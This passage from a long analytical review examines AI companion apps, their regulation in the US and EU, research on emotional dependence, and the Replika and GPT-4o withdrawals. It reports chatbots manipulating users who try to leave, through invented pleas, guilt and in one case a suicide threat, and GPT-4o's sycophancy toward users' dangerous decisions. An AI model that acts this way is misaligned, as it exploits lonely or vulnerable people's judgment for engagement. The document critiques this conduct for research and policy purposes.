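De Freitas and colleagues count an emotional message as manipulative if an app uses it to try to keep a user who has signaled an intention to leave. Most such messages exploit the user's judgment, but a message that delays someone can also inform them. "Before you go, your interview is at nine, so set an alarm" delays the user for a few seconds to tell them something they would want to know. "I want to say one more thing", when the app has nothing in particular to say, works only by making the user curious. "I need you" exploits the user's decency by appealing to a need that nobody has good reason to believe exists.

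Whether a message is manipulative depends on how it works, so a chatbot can manipulate people even if it has no intentions. Any blame falls on the operator and depends on what it knew or could easily have found out.

A defender of the apps could point out that human partners plead too, which excuses the mildest replies but not the harshest. Most adults can hear "You're leaving already?" as a convention without feeling pushed, but threatening suicide to stop a partner from leaving is a well-known form of abuse between humans. A person who says "stay ten more minutes" is usually expressing a real wish rather than manipulating anybody, and will lose sleep too. A companion's plea doesn't express a real wish, and the operator profits from the extra minutes.

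The stronger defense is that fiction is meant to stir emotion. Serial novels end chapters on cliffhangers, which exploit the same curiosity as a chatbot that answers a goodbye with "one more thing", and readers enjoy them. A user who chooses a possessive vampire has asked for possessiveness, and a hand on the arm is part of that story. De Freitas and colleagues counted such replies without considering the type of character, so their figure probably includes some that the user would have welcomed.

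But a user who types "I'm going offline now" has usually stopped role-playing. The app could let the vampire be as jealous as the user likes during the story and answer a real goodbye plainly. It would sometimes mistake a character's "I have to go" for the user's own, but a plain farewell would do the story little damage. Chen and Hiniker similarly recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

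### US consumer law

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics match the Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns as designs that work by "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy". That description comes from a 2022 staff report by the Commission, the main American consumer regulator. The legal tests for deception and unfairness are narrower than the report's description.

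The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that affects their choices. "I need you" is false as far as anyone can tell, but the operator would answer that its users know they are talking to software. The FTC could respond that it judges a practice from the standpoint of the group it targets, and some of these apps seek out lonely people. "One more thing" would be easier to challenge if nothing follows. Chen and Hiniker recount a partial precedent from the dating business: the FTC sued Match Group in 2019 over notifications about supposed admirers, and the company is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising. Those notifications helped to sell subscriptions, so a hint that only produces three more free messages is a weaker case, though on an app like BIMOBIMO the messages can cost money.

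A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A delay of 82 seconds is not a substantial injury, the FTC does not ordinarily count emotional distress alone as one, and the user can close the app. An unfairness case based on the experiments would therefore fail. It would be much stronger if the FTC could show that pleading had led dependent users to run up large bills. Some states and China have already written rules against these tactics.

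### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. De Freitas and colleagues cite its ban on "subliminal" techniques, but that ban does not fit these messages, because the user reads the plea and can understand the request. The same article also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

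The experiments support the claim that pleas change decisions, but they provide no evidence of significant harm. The threat of suicide comes much closer to meeting that requirement, since it frightened the woman who received it and could easily have kept her in an abusive relationship. The parties would also dispute the word "purposefully". The Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the harm, but a lawyer could still argue that a model which picked up pleading from novels had no purpose. A related ban on AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances also requires significant harm. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the Act was not designed with people's relationships with chatbots in mind.

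### The EU's new proposals

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, suits farewell messages better because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the main prohibition, Article 10, would bar traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behavior. In a companion app the conversation is most of the interface, so a regulator could reasonably apply Article 10 to the app's replies, though the drafters may have had buttons and menus in mind.

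Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that Article 3 of the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A plea that only prolongs the conversation could therefore be unlawful even if the user never pays and the operator objects that a longer chat is not an economic decision.

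The proposal also bans ten designs outright. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, by Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the campaign group European Digital Rights, lists among them fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. One "You're leaving already?" is not a repeated attempt, but a string of pleas like those Jessie sent after one participant's goodbye might be.

Another provision, Article 17, is weaker. It lists certain AI interactions alongside autoplay and engagement streaks as features that can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to offer an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. An off switch works better for autoplay than for pleading, because a user who worries about hurting a companion's feelings is unlikely to look for the setting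 that stops the pleading. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that the switch must not become a defense for manipulation. Making pleading opt-in would work better, and it would also answer the argument from fiction, since users who want a companion to play a jealous vampire could turn the pleading on.

The proposal's protections for vulnerable consumers may not cover many lonely users. It counts people as vulnerable because of age, disability, or misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair their judgment. A recent widow who talks to a companion all night might qualify, but loneliness alone might not. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so the text may change.

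For minors, the Commission has proposed a stricter rule in the EU KIDS Act of September 17, 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh describes a bot that acts upset when a child leaves as falling in the gray area between regular use and reliance. The operator would have to judge in advance whether such a reply is likely to create dependence, and it may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also sees a gap in the article because it does not expressly address how companies train their models. This may matter little for farewells,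 since the duty covers the system's behavior, whether the company planned it or the model learned it from novels.

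## Trials and long-term studies of attached users

Experiments on a single goodbye cannot show whether a companion creates emotional dependence, the central question in the EU's proposed rule for minors. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much one model behaved like a friend and had 2,028 British adults talk to it for a month.

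### How the researchers adjusted the model

A written instruction can make a chatbot friendlier, but a user can get it to ignore the instruction. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download. The model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. The researchers looked for a second list, called a steering vector, that would make the model more relationship-seeking when added to the first.

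The researchers found the vector by training on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The training adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They could multiply the vector by a number, λ, to set its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual. At λ = 1 it joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user's life, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. If someone mentioned a bad day at work, the model at λ = 1 might say it knew the feeling, while at λ = −1 it might list ways to reduce stress.

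In a preliminary test, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while its replies stayed coherent. But the model also became more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so the trial cannot separate the effect of relationship-seeking from that of sycophancy.

In the main trial, participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five settings from −1 to 1, with about 400 people in each. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations stayed to the end. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions a month later.

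### Liking fell as sadness at parting rose

The table compares the two settings above zero with the two below. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
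| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
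| Emotional health | 0.00 | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health | +0.04 (no clear difference) | Measured only at the start and end |

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, as did ratings of how engaging the model was, the tendency to see it as a friend and the wish for future companionship. At λ = 1 participants liked the model less and grew less attached to it, perhaps because a machine that claims a life of its own makes people uneasy. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were approaching the setting that produced the most attachment.

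"Separation distress", the study's term for sadness at the end of the week, rose by about 1.9 points a week, plus another 0.6 for each unit of λ. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. It may therefore reflect the coming loss, like the grief users feel when an operator shuts a companion down, more than attachment that grew week by week.

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their wanting, measured as separation distress, rose or fell. The 23% who wanted the model more while liking it less showed what they call a sign of "dependency formation". About 25% of people who talked to a relationship-seeking model showed this pattern, compared with about 21% of those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one, or one additional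 person in every 23. When the conversations were also personal, it was one additional person in every 11. "Dependency formation" is too strong a term for what the trial measured, because the four possible patterns cover all the participants, so people whose feelings barely changed probably counted too. The trial's fixed schedule also gave nobody the chance to overuse the model.

Relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood slightly more right after each chat, but this advantage also shrank. Emotional health at the end differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of about 0.05 either way, which rules out a large average benefit or harm from a few minutes a day but not harm to someone who talks to a companion for six hours. People who spent the month on personal matters ended slightly worse off than those who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People who had only one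 session did about as well as those who discussed personal matters, so personal conversations may simply have been less useful than political ones. The trial compared styles and subjects of conversation and had no randomized group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all is good or bad for people.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who had chosen to use Character.AI themselves, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Under 4% of these users described the chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner. Those who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their original reasons for using it. This fits the accounts of people who became attached by accident.

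Users who were more involved with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The effects were small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, equivalent to a third of a point on an IQ test. Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but their estimates suggest that it explains about a quarter. The remaining association was about 0.06 standard deviations, which fell just short of statistical significance but may still be real.

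The study also cannot show that companions reduced human contact, because it measured contact only at follow-up. If a woman moved to a city where she knew nobody, she might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to her companion more. Her survey answers would look the same as if the companion had caused her isolation.

Attrition adds to the uncertainty. The study lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website that recruited and paid them. People probably leave such a site for reasons unrelated to AI, but the participants who returned differed from those who dropped out. They had used chatbots less intensively at the start, reported lower well-being, and were more often single. The heaviest users, about whom lawmakers worry most, were the most likely to drop out. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return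 and adjusts the results accordingly, but it works only as well as the known facts about participants predict who returns.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run at the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. An early version reported some advantages for voice, which the press repeated, but the revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whatever their group.

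That last result could mean that heavy use made people lonelier or that lonely people talked more, because people were assigned a chatbot at random but chose how long to talk. A year-long survey supports both explanations. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, it covered 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, of whom 979 answered all four rounds. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports that more social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness later when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later.

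Only a trial that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot or not can separate the two. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 people and that the first group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

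This trial is the best evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot can cause harm, but it has limits. In its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so a clear result can still be too small for most individuals to notice. The researchers also told participants to have these conversations, and having to find a personal problem to discuss every day may lead someone to dwell on problems. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. People who seek out a companion because they need one could respond differently.

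### Evidence of relief

De Freitas, who led the study of farewell messages, also worked on the main experiments showing a benefit, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). Talking to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes reduced participants' loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend*, a helpful but unemotional chatbot had a smaller effect and a deliberately useless one had none. In another experiment, participants felt less lonely after daily conversations over a week. In a separate randomized study of 120 severely lonely students, reported in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness*, Replika reduced loneliness among students who followed a detailed plan for using it.

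A longer comparison was less favorable. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either messaging a supportive chatbot named Sam, texting another new student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, though Sam eased bad moods more than the journal did. The results would be consistent if a chatbot temporarily relieves the feeling of loneliness without making someone more connected to other people.

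In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a study of 16 young adults' farewells to AI partners, participants describe benefits that loneliness scales would miss. One used Kindroid to calm himself during autistic meltdowns between therapy sessions, and could rejoin his family after about 20 minutes. Another took her medication more regularly because her companion encouraged her. A woman who used Replika called the relationship a trial run and said the chatbot's pep talks helped her make friends when she started college.

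The same interviews contain clear accounts of emotional dependence. One woman chatted with her companion from waking until she fell asleep, skipped classes and stopped studying for exams. Another could not stay away from her companion for more than a few days and compared the relationship to taking drugs. Seven of the 16 interviewees had broken up with a companion, and five of those had gone back. Four thought their companion might one day join them in a shared reality, in this life or after death.

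The same person often experienced both benefit and harm. The woman who made friends at college had also stopped gaming and calling her existing friends while she was with her companion. Another learned to handle her anger better but found it harder to comfort people. A man said his companion had helped him give up anxiety medication and therapy, which he considered a success, though nobody in the study had checked whether it was medically wise. Like what participants said about farewells, these accounts show that such effects can happen, but not how common they are.

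### Why liking a companion and being better off can differ

People can tell right away whether they enjoyed a conversation with an AI companion, but they cannot easily tell what they would have done instead. A man who enjoys chatting with one through dinner may not consider that he would otherwise have called a friend. This is consistent with the French trial, in which people enjoyed their conversations and ate alone more often.

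The student trial suggests a second reason. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with care when texting a person. Comforting an AI companion helps nobody, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks people feel they matter partly because they can give support as well as receive it.

Training on users' ratings can widen the gap, because relationship-seeking models have their largest advantage in the first conversation. In the month-long trial, 62% of that advantage had disappeared by the twentieth session. A company that relies on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much its customers want a chatbot that acts like a friend.

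Effects almost certainly differ between people, though researchers know little about how. Elizabeth Dunn, the student trial's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people and says companions might help someone more isolated, such as an elderly person. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A housebound widower who talks to a companion may be giving up television rather than time with other people.

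People who already have AI companions may bond quickly with new ones. Hwang and colleagues had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. Part of the bond therefore comes from the users themselves, which supports Shi and colleagues' view that companion laws should cover general-purpose assistants.

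### How researchers measure dependence

Many questionnaires borrow from research on addiction. Hwang and colleagues define three of its signs: salience, when an activity dominates someone's thinking and behavior; tolerance, when they need more of it for the same effect; and withdrawal, when stopping feels unpleasant. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) proposes a scale with statements such as "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life". People could agree with that about a spouse or a dog, so the statement is better evidence of attachment than of dependence.

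Questionnaires can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who called themselves dependent on AI mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales. Their typical score for always needing chatbots to be available was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1 for the other participants. The scales distinguish the two groups, but a legal threshold set at "agree" would exclude most people who call themselves dependent.

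Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 Character.AI and Replika transcripts donated by 110 adults, after removing those that were only role-play. They looked separately for 14 behaviors linked to overreliance and for signs of harm. At least one of the behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and visible harm in 10.5%. A system that flagged every transcript with any of these behaviors would therefore flag about six for each one that showed harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on repeated and combined patterns. That approach would still miss harm that users never mention to the chatbot.

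None of these methods fully measures dependence. The month-long trial measured wanting and liking, the Character.AI study measured time with other people, and the transcripts contain only what users wrote. A good test would include questions about whether users had tried and failed to cut down, and what they had given up.

### What a rule against dependence would need

Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a law that bans only extreme behavior, such as a companion claiming to have had a childhood, would allow the setting that produced the most attachment. A ban on false claims of human experience may still be worthwhile because the claims mislead people, but it is unlikely to prevent much dependence.

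A more promising rule would require operators to test for dependence. Kirk and colleagues' trial offers a model. An operator could randomly give users different versions of its companion for at least a month, since a single-session test would favor the wrong version. It could then measure whether users had tried to cut down and how often they saw friends. To detect a rise from 21% to 25% reliably, the operator would need about 1,500 people in each group. That is easy for a company with millions of users and hard for a new one, so the duty could begin above a certain size.

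Requiring operators to identify dependent individuals is riskier. Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available models could satisfactorily detect 12 of the 14 behaviors, so the monitoring is feasible, but the operator would have to analyze its users' most intimate conversations. It would also have to decide how to respond to the users it identified. Some of the young adults in Chen and Hiniker's interviews found reminders that they were talking to an AI painful. One woman's chatbot kept telling her to love someone in the real world, and she pleaded with it for three or four days until it agreed to be her partner. Another participant, who had put her phone in a drawer to study, wanted help limiting her use. Limits that users set for themselves would have suited her, and would not require a company to diagnose anyone.

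For adults, the evidence supports testing and voluntary limits more than a ban on attachment, since the average effects are small and some people clearly benefit. The evidence on minors is much thinner. The month-long trial, the Character.AI study and the French trial all enrolled only adults, and children may form bonds more easily and find them harder to break. A legislature can reasonably protect children before the evidence is complete, as it does with gambling. Researchers are unlikely to get permission to assign 13-year-olds to the version of a chatbot that adults found hardest to give up, so better evidence must come from children who already use companions and from operators' records.

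## Replika and GPT-4o: when the company changes or withdraws a companion

When an operator learns that its companion is harming people, it usually changes the companion, and users attached to the old version lose it. This happened to Replika's users in 2023, and in 2025 and 2026 to people attached to GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year. In China, a rule against emotional dependence has also led operators to shut down personas.

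### Italy's order and Replika's filter

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, Replika's operator, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so Luka blocked Replika's app and website there. The Garante was mainly concerned about children. Luka said that Replika was for adults, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Luka also relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for processing their data, but minors cannot make binding contracts under Italian law.

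That February, Replika companions around the world also stopped taking part in erotic roleplay. Andrew McCarroll, who had started using the app with his wife's blessing while she was ill, said Luka had "basically lobotomized my Replika" and the person he knew was gone. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had "never promised any adult content". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) also quotes Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, who said sexting and roleplay were part of the business model. Rodichev's account fits better with Luka's practice of offering the romantic setting only to paying customers.

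Kuyda said that the filter had nothing to do with the Italian order and that Luka had been working on it long before, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. But on March 31, Luka sent the Italian regulator, the Garante, a list of its responses to the order. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the list included limiting sexual conversations to people who were already active users on February 1, the day before the order. Luka may have planned a filter for its own reasons and then presented it to the regulator as a sign of good faith.

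The Garante suspended the block in June 2023 on six conditions, none of which barred adults from sexual conversation. The conditions included an age gate, a waiting period to stop children from immediately trying again with a different birth date, and an easy way for users to obtain, correct or delete their data.

The February 1 cutoff was also a concession to existing users, who got back the erotic roleplay they had lost. Newcomers did not get it, so they could not form the same attachment. Users in Italy did not benefit. Luka offered to give them a free version and a paid version with romance but no sex, and argued that payment card details would serve as an extra age check.

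### The fine and the American complaint

In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka five million euros, mostly for its conduct up to February 2023. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, including the development of its language model. Its privacy policy was available only in English and cited an American children's privacy law that does not apply in Italy. The Garante also found the new age check deficient. According to IAPP, a user could register with a false adult age and then edit the profile without Luka checking again. The Garante ordered Luka to fix these problems. In a May 2025 press release, it also announced that it had opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model.

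Luka appealed, and the Garante's website lists the appeal as pending. A similar case suggests that Luka has a real chance. A notice on the page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that in March 2026 a Rome court upheld OpenAI's appeal against that decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point about cross-border enforcement. Under EU law, the regulator of the country where a company has its main European establishment generally leads cross-border cases. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only European establishment was in the Netherlands.

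In January 2025 three American advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint about Replika with the Federal Trade Commission. They alleged that Luka had made deceptive claims about mental health, income, language learning and relationships, used fabricated testimonials, misrepresented scientific research, and designed Replika to foster emotional dependence. Such a complaint only asks the FTC to investigate. That September the FTC demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, but not from Luka.

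The fine and the complaint both treat Replika as a danger to its users. Neither helps McCarroll, who objected that Luka had taken his companion away. Many others felt the same. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes a study in which Replika users equated the removal of erotic roleplay with their companion's death.

Lai also describes Jaime Banks's research on the shutdown of another companion app, Soulmate. Soulmate users spoke of deletion, departure and death, and how they coped depended partly on whether they thought the persona could exist outside the app. Those who did tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who didn't mourned it.

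### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users came to value its humor and warmth. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had taken this warmth too far, leading the model to flatter people and agree with dangerous decisions.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and at the launch demonstration it had the old model write its own eulogy. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It then withdrew the model in stages. The later stages apply to the API, the paid interface programmers use to connect their own software to a model.

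| Date | What users lost |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o's replies in some sensitive or emotional conversations, which OpenAI began to route to another model |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, announced 15 days earlier |
| February 17, 2026 | The API version that matched the one in ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | GPT-4o in the custom chatbots of business and education customers |
| October 23, 2026 | The original May 2024 version in the API |
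| January 14, 2027 (scheduled) | GPT-4o in the API altogether |

The February 17 date comes from Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and the last date from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). OpenAI told users in January 2026 that nothing would change in the API "at this time". This did little to help someone with an AI companion, because the version it had been running on left the API 19 days later. Old conversations stayed in ChatGPT, but newer models now continue them, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

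OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and because newer models included what people liked about it, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A petition disputed the first reason because free users could not select GPT-4o and paying users had to keep switching back to it by hand. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

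OpenAI did not mention lawsuits in the announcement. Families had begun to sue the company in August 2025, and seven more suits filed together in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Cheong counts eight suits over the model's overly validating replies and presents them as the background to the retirement, which is plausible. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not reliably behave as it should, and had hoped that it would die soon. If safety was part of the reason, OpenAI would have served users better by saying so, because people who believed that the problem was low demand offered to keep paying.

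Users protested GPT-4o's withdrawal for much longer than the notice period OpenAI had given. On February 28, 2026, more than thirty people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It had also promised progress toward a version of ChatGPT for adults, which might have suited some of these users, but it abandoned this "adult mode" in March.

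### What studies of GPT-4o users found

Lai studied the first wave of protest by collecting 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and found that about 27% expressed a personal attachment, such as calling the model a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice a "huge blow". Some objected mainly to having no choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

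Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. A post could count toward up to two reasons. Posts citing trust or the relationship made up about 15% of the posts Wu could classify, well below Lai's 27%, probably because Wu counted attachment only when a writer used it as an argument. Both studies describe committed protesters, not typical users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged about ten posts each.

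*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines people with AI partners, using 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, interviews with 13 people, and 43 survey responses, which were all that remained of 502 after spam and poor answers were removed. A third of the Reddit material discussed model changes and how to cope with them. The community's language had been growing slightly more positive and more confident before GPT-5's release, but both trends reversed afterward.

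The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Reddit let the researchers download only about a thousand top posts and a thousand new ones per search, so posts from before the release were more likely to be popular ones, which tend to be cheerful. The interviews are more informative. Participants generally thought the company was silencing their companion, not that he had turned into someone else, and one survey respondent described OpenAI as refusing "to let him speak". Many moved the persona to another company's chatbot, where it behaved somewhat differently. They found Claude kind but less spontaneous, and Grok like a "frat-boy". A few preferred the change, including one who said the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

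Users may also be wrong about what they lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, rejects the complaint that GPT-4o's successors lacked empathy and suggests that users protested out of grief rather than a rational judgment that the model had become less capable. But a clinical test of empathy cannot settle whether a particular persona survived, because a successor may be just as empathetic without being the companion a user knew.

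### When protecting some users hurts others

A reliable age check was a fairly clear solution to the conflict at Replika, because it could have separated the children the Garante wanted to protect from the adults who wanted the roleplay back. Luka did not have one, and adults around the world lost the feature for a time.

GPT-4o's readiness to approve of what users said comforted some adults and allegedly harmed others, so age does not separate the two groups. Suppose a widow tells the model that she still sets a place at the table for her husband, and it replies that this is a beautiful way to love him. The same trait could lead it to praise a man for deciding to stop taking his psychiatric medication. A developer can train a model to distinguish the two cases better, but the more cautious model will sometimes give the widow a crisis hotline number.

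OpenAI tried to separate conversations instead of people. Its router sent sensitive or emotional messages to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. But those were often the messages that mattered most to someone with an AI partner. Cheong quotes a user whose AI husband of ten months "rejected me for the first time" after a declaration of love. Other users petitioned OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o. A visible label when the model switched would have addressed this complaint, but it would not have made the reply less hurtful.

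Death is a worse harm than grief, so a company is justified in changing a dangerous model even if many people love it. But a sudden change could also be dangerous, because some attached users are themselves at risk and would lose a main source of support overnight. The lawsuits are a reason to remove the excessive validation, but not a reason to do it without warning users, as happened in August 2025.

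### What a user who loses a companion can claim

Contract law offers users little because operators reserve so much discretion in their terms. Zhan and colleagues found that several companies treat continued use as consent to new terms. Replika's terms give Luka a "perpetual, irrevocable" license to what users write, so it can keep using the conversations after the companion has changed.

American courts rarely award damages for distress over a broken contract, except when breaching that kind of contract is especially likely to cause serious distress, as with funeral contracts. A companion subscription arguably fits that exception, but the user would first have to prove a breach, which is very hard when the terms let the company make any change.

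Consumers in the European Union are better protected. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a company may alter a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the consumer, they can cancel within 30 days at no cost and recover prepaid fees for the remaining period. This right does not apply if the company lets them keep the unaltered version at no extra charge. Someone who had bought a year of Replika in January 2023 for its erotic roleplay could therefore have made a good case for a partial refund, but could not have forced Luka to restore the roleplay.

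American consumer law also offers mainly financial remedies. In 2016 Nest disabled Revolv, a home-automation hub that customers had already bought. FTC staff considered whether this was unfair and closed the inquiry partly because Nest had offered refunds. A Replika customer who subscribed because of advertised romantic features could argue that removing them was deceptive. A monthly ChatGPT subscriber would have lost very little money.

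Data access rights are more useful to someone who wants the companion back, because a copy of the chats helps them rebuild the persona elsewhere. European law also lets people transfer data they have provided from one service to another, but it is unclear whether this covers the companion's replies, which the user did not write. Users also cannot recover their contribution to the model. Luka told the Garante that it improves the model using fragments of conversations and users' reactions, after removing identifying details and shuffling the fragments.

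### Remedies and their cost in safety

The least burdensome remedy would be to require companies to announce a retirement in advance. In 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o, while business customers had about nine weeks to replace the model in their custom chatbots. Someone whose closest confidant is a chatbot should get at least as much notice as a business replacing a customer-service bot. Two or three months' notice of a planned retirement would add little risk if the model was already on sale and the company kept its safeguards running. The rule would need an exception for urgent defects, since three months' notice of the April 2025 reversal would have helped nobody. Companies using the exception should have to explain the danger publicly, or they could call any unpopular change an emergency. Notice may also be painful, because people could spend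 the last weeks talking to the companion more than ever.

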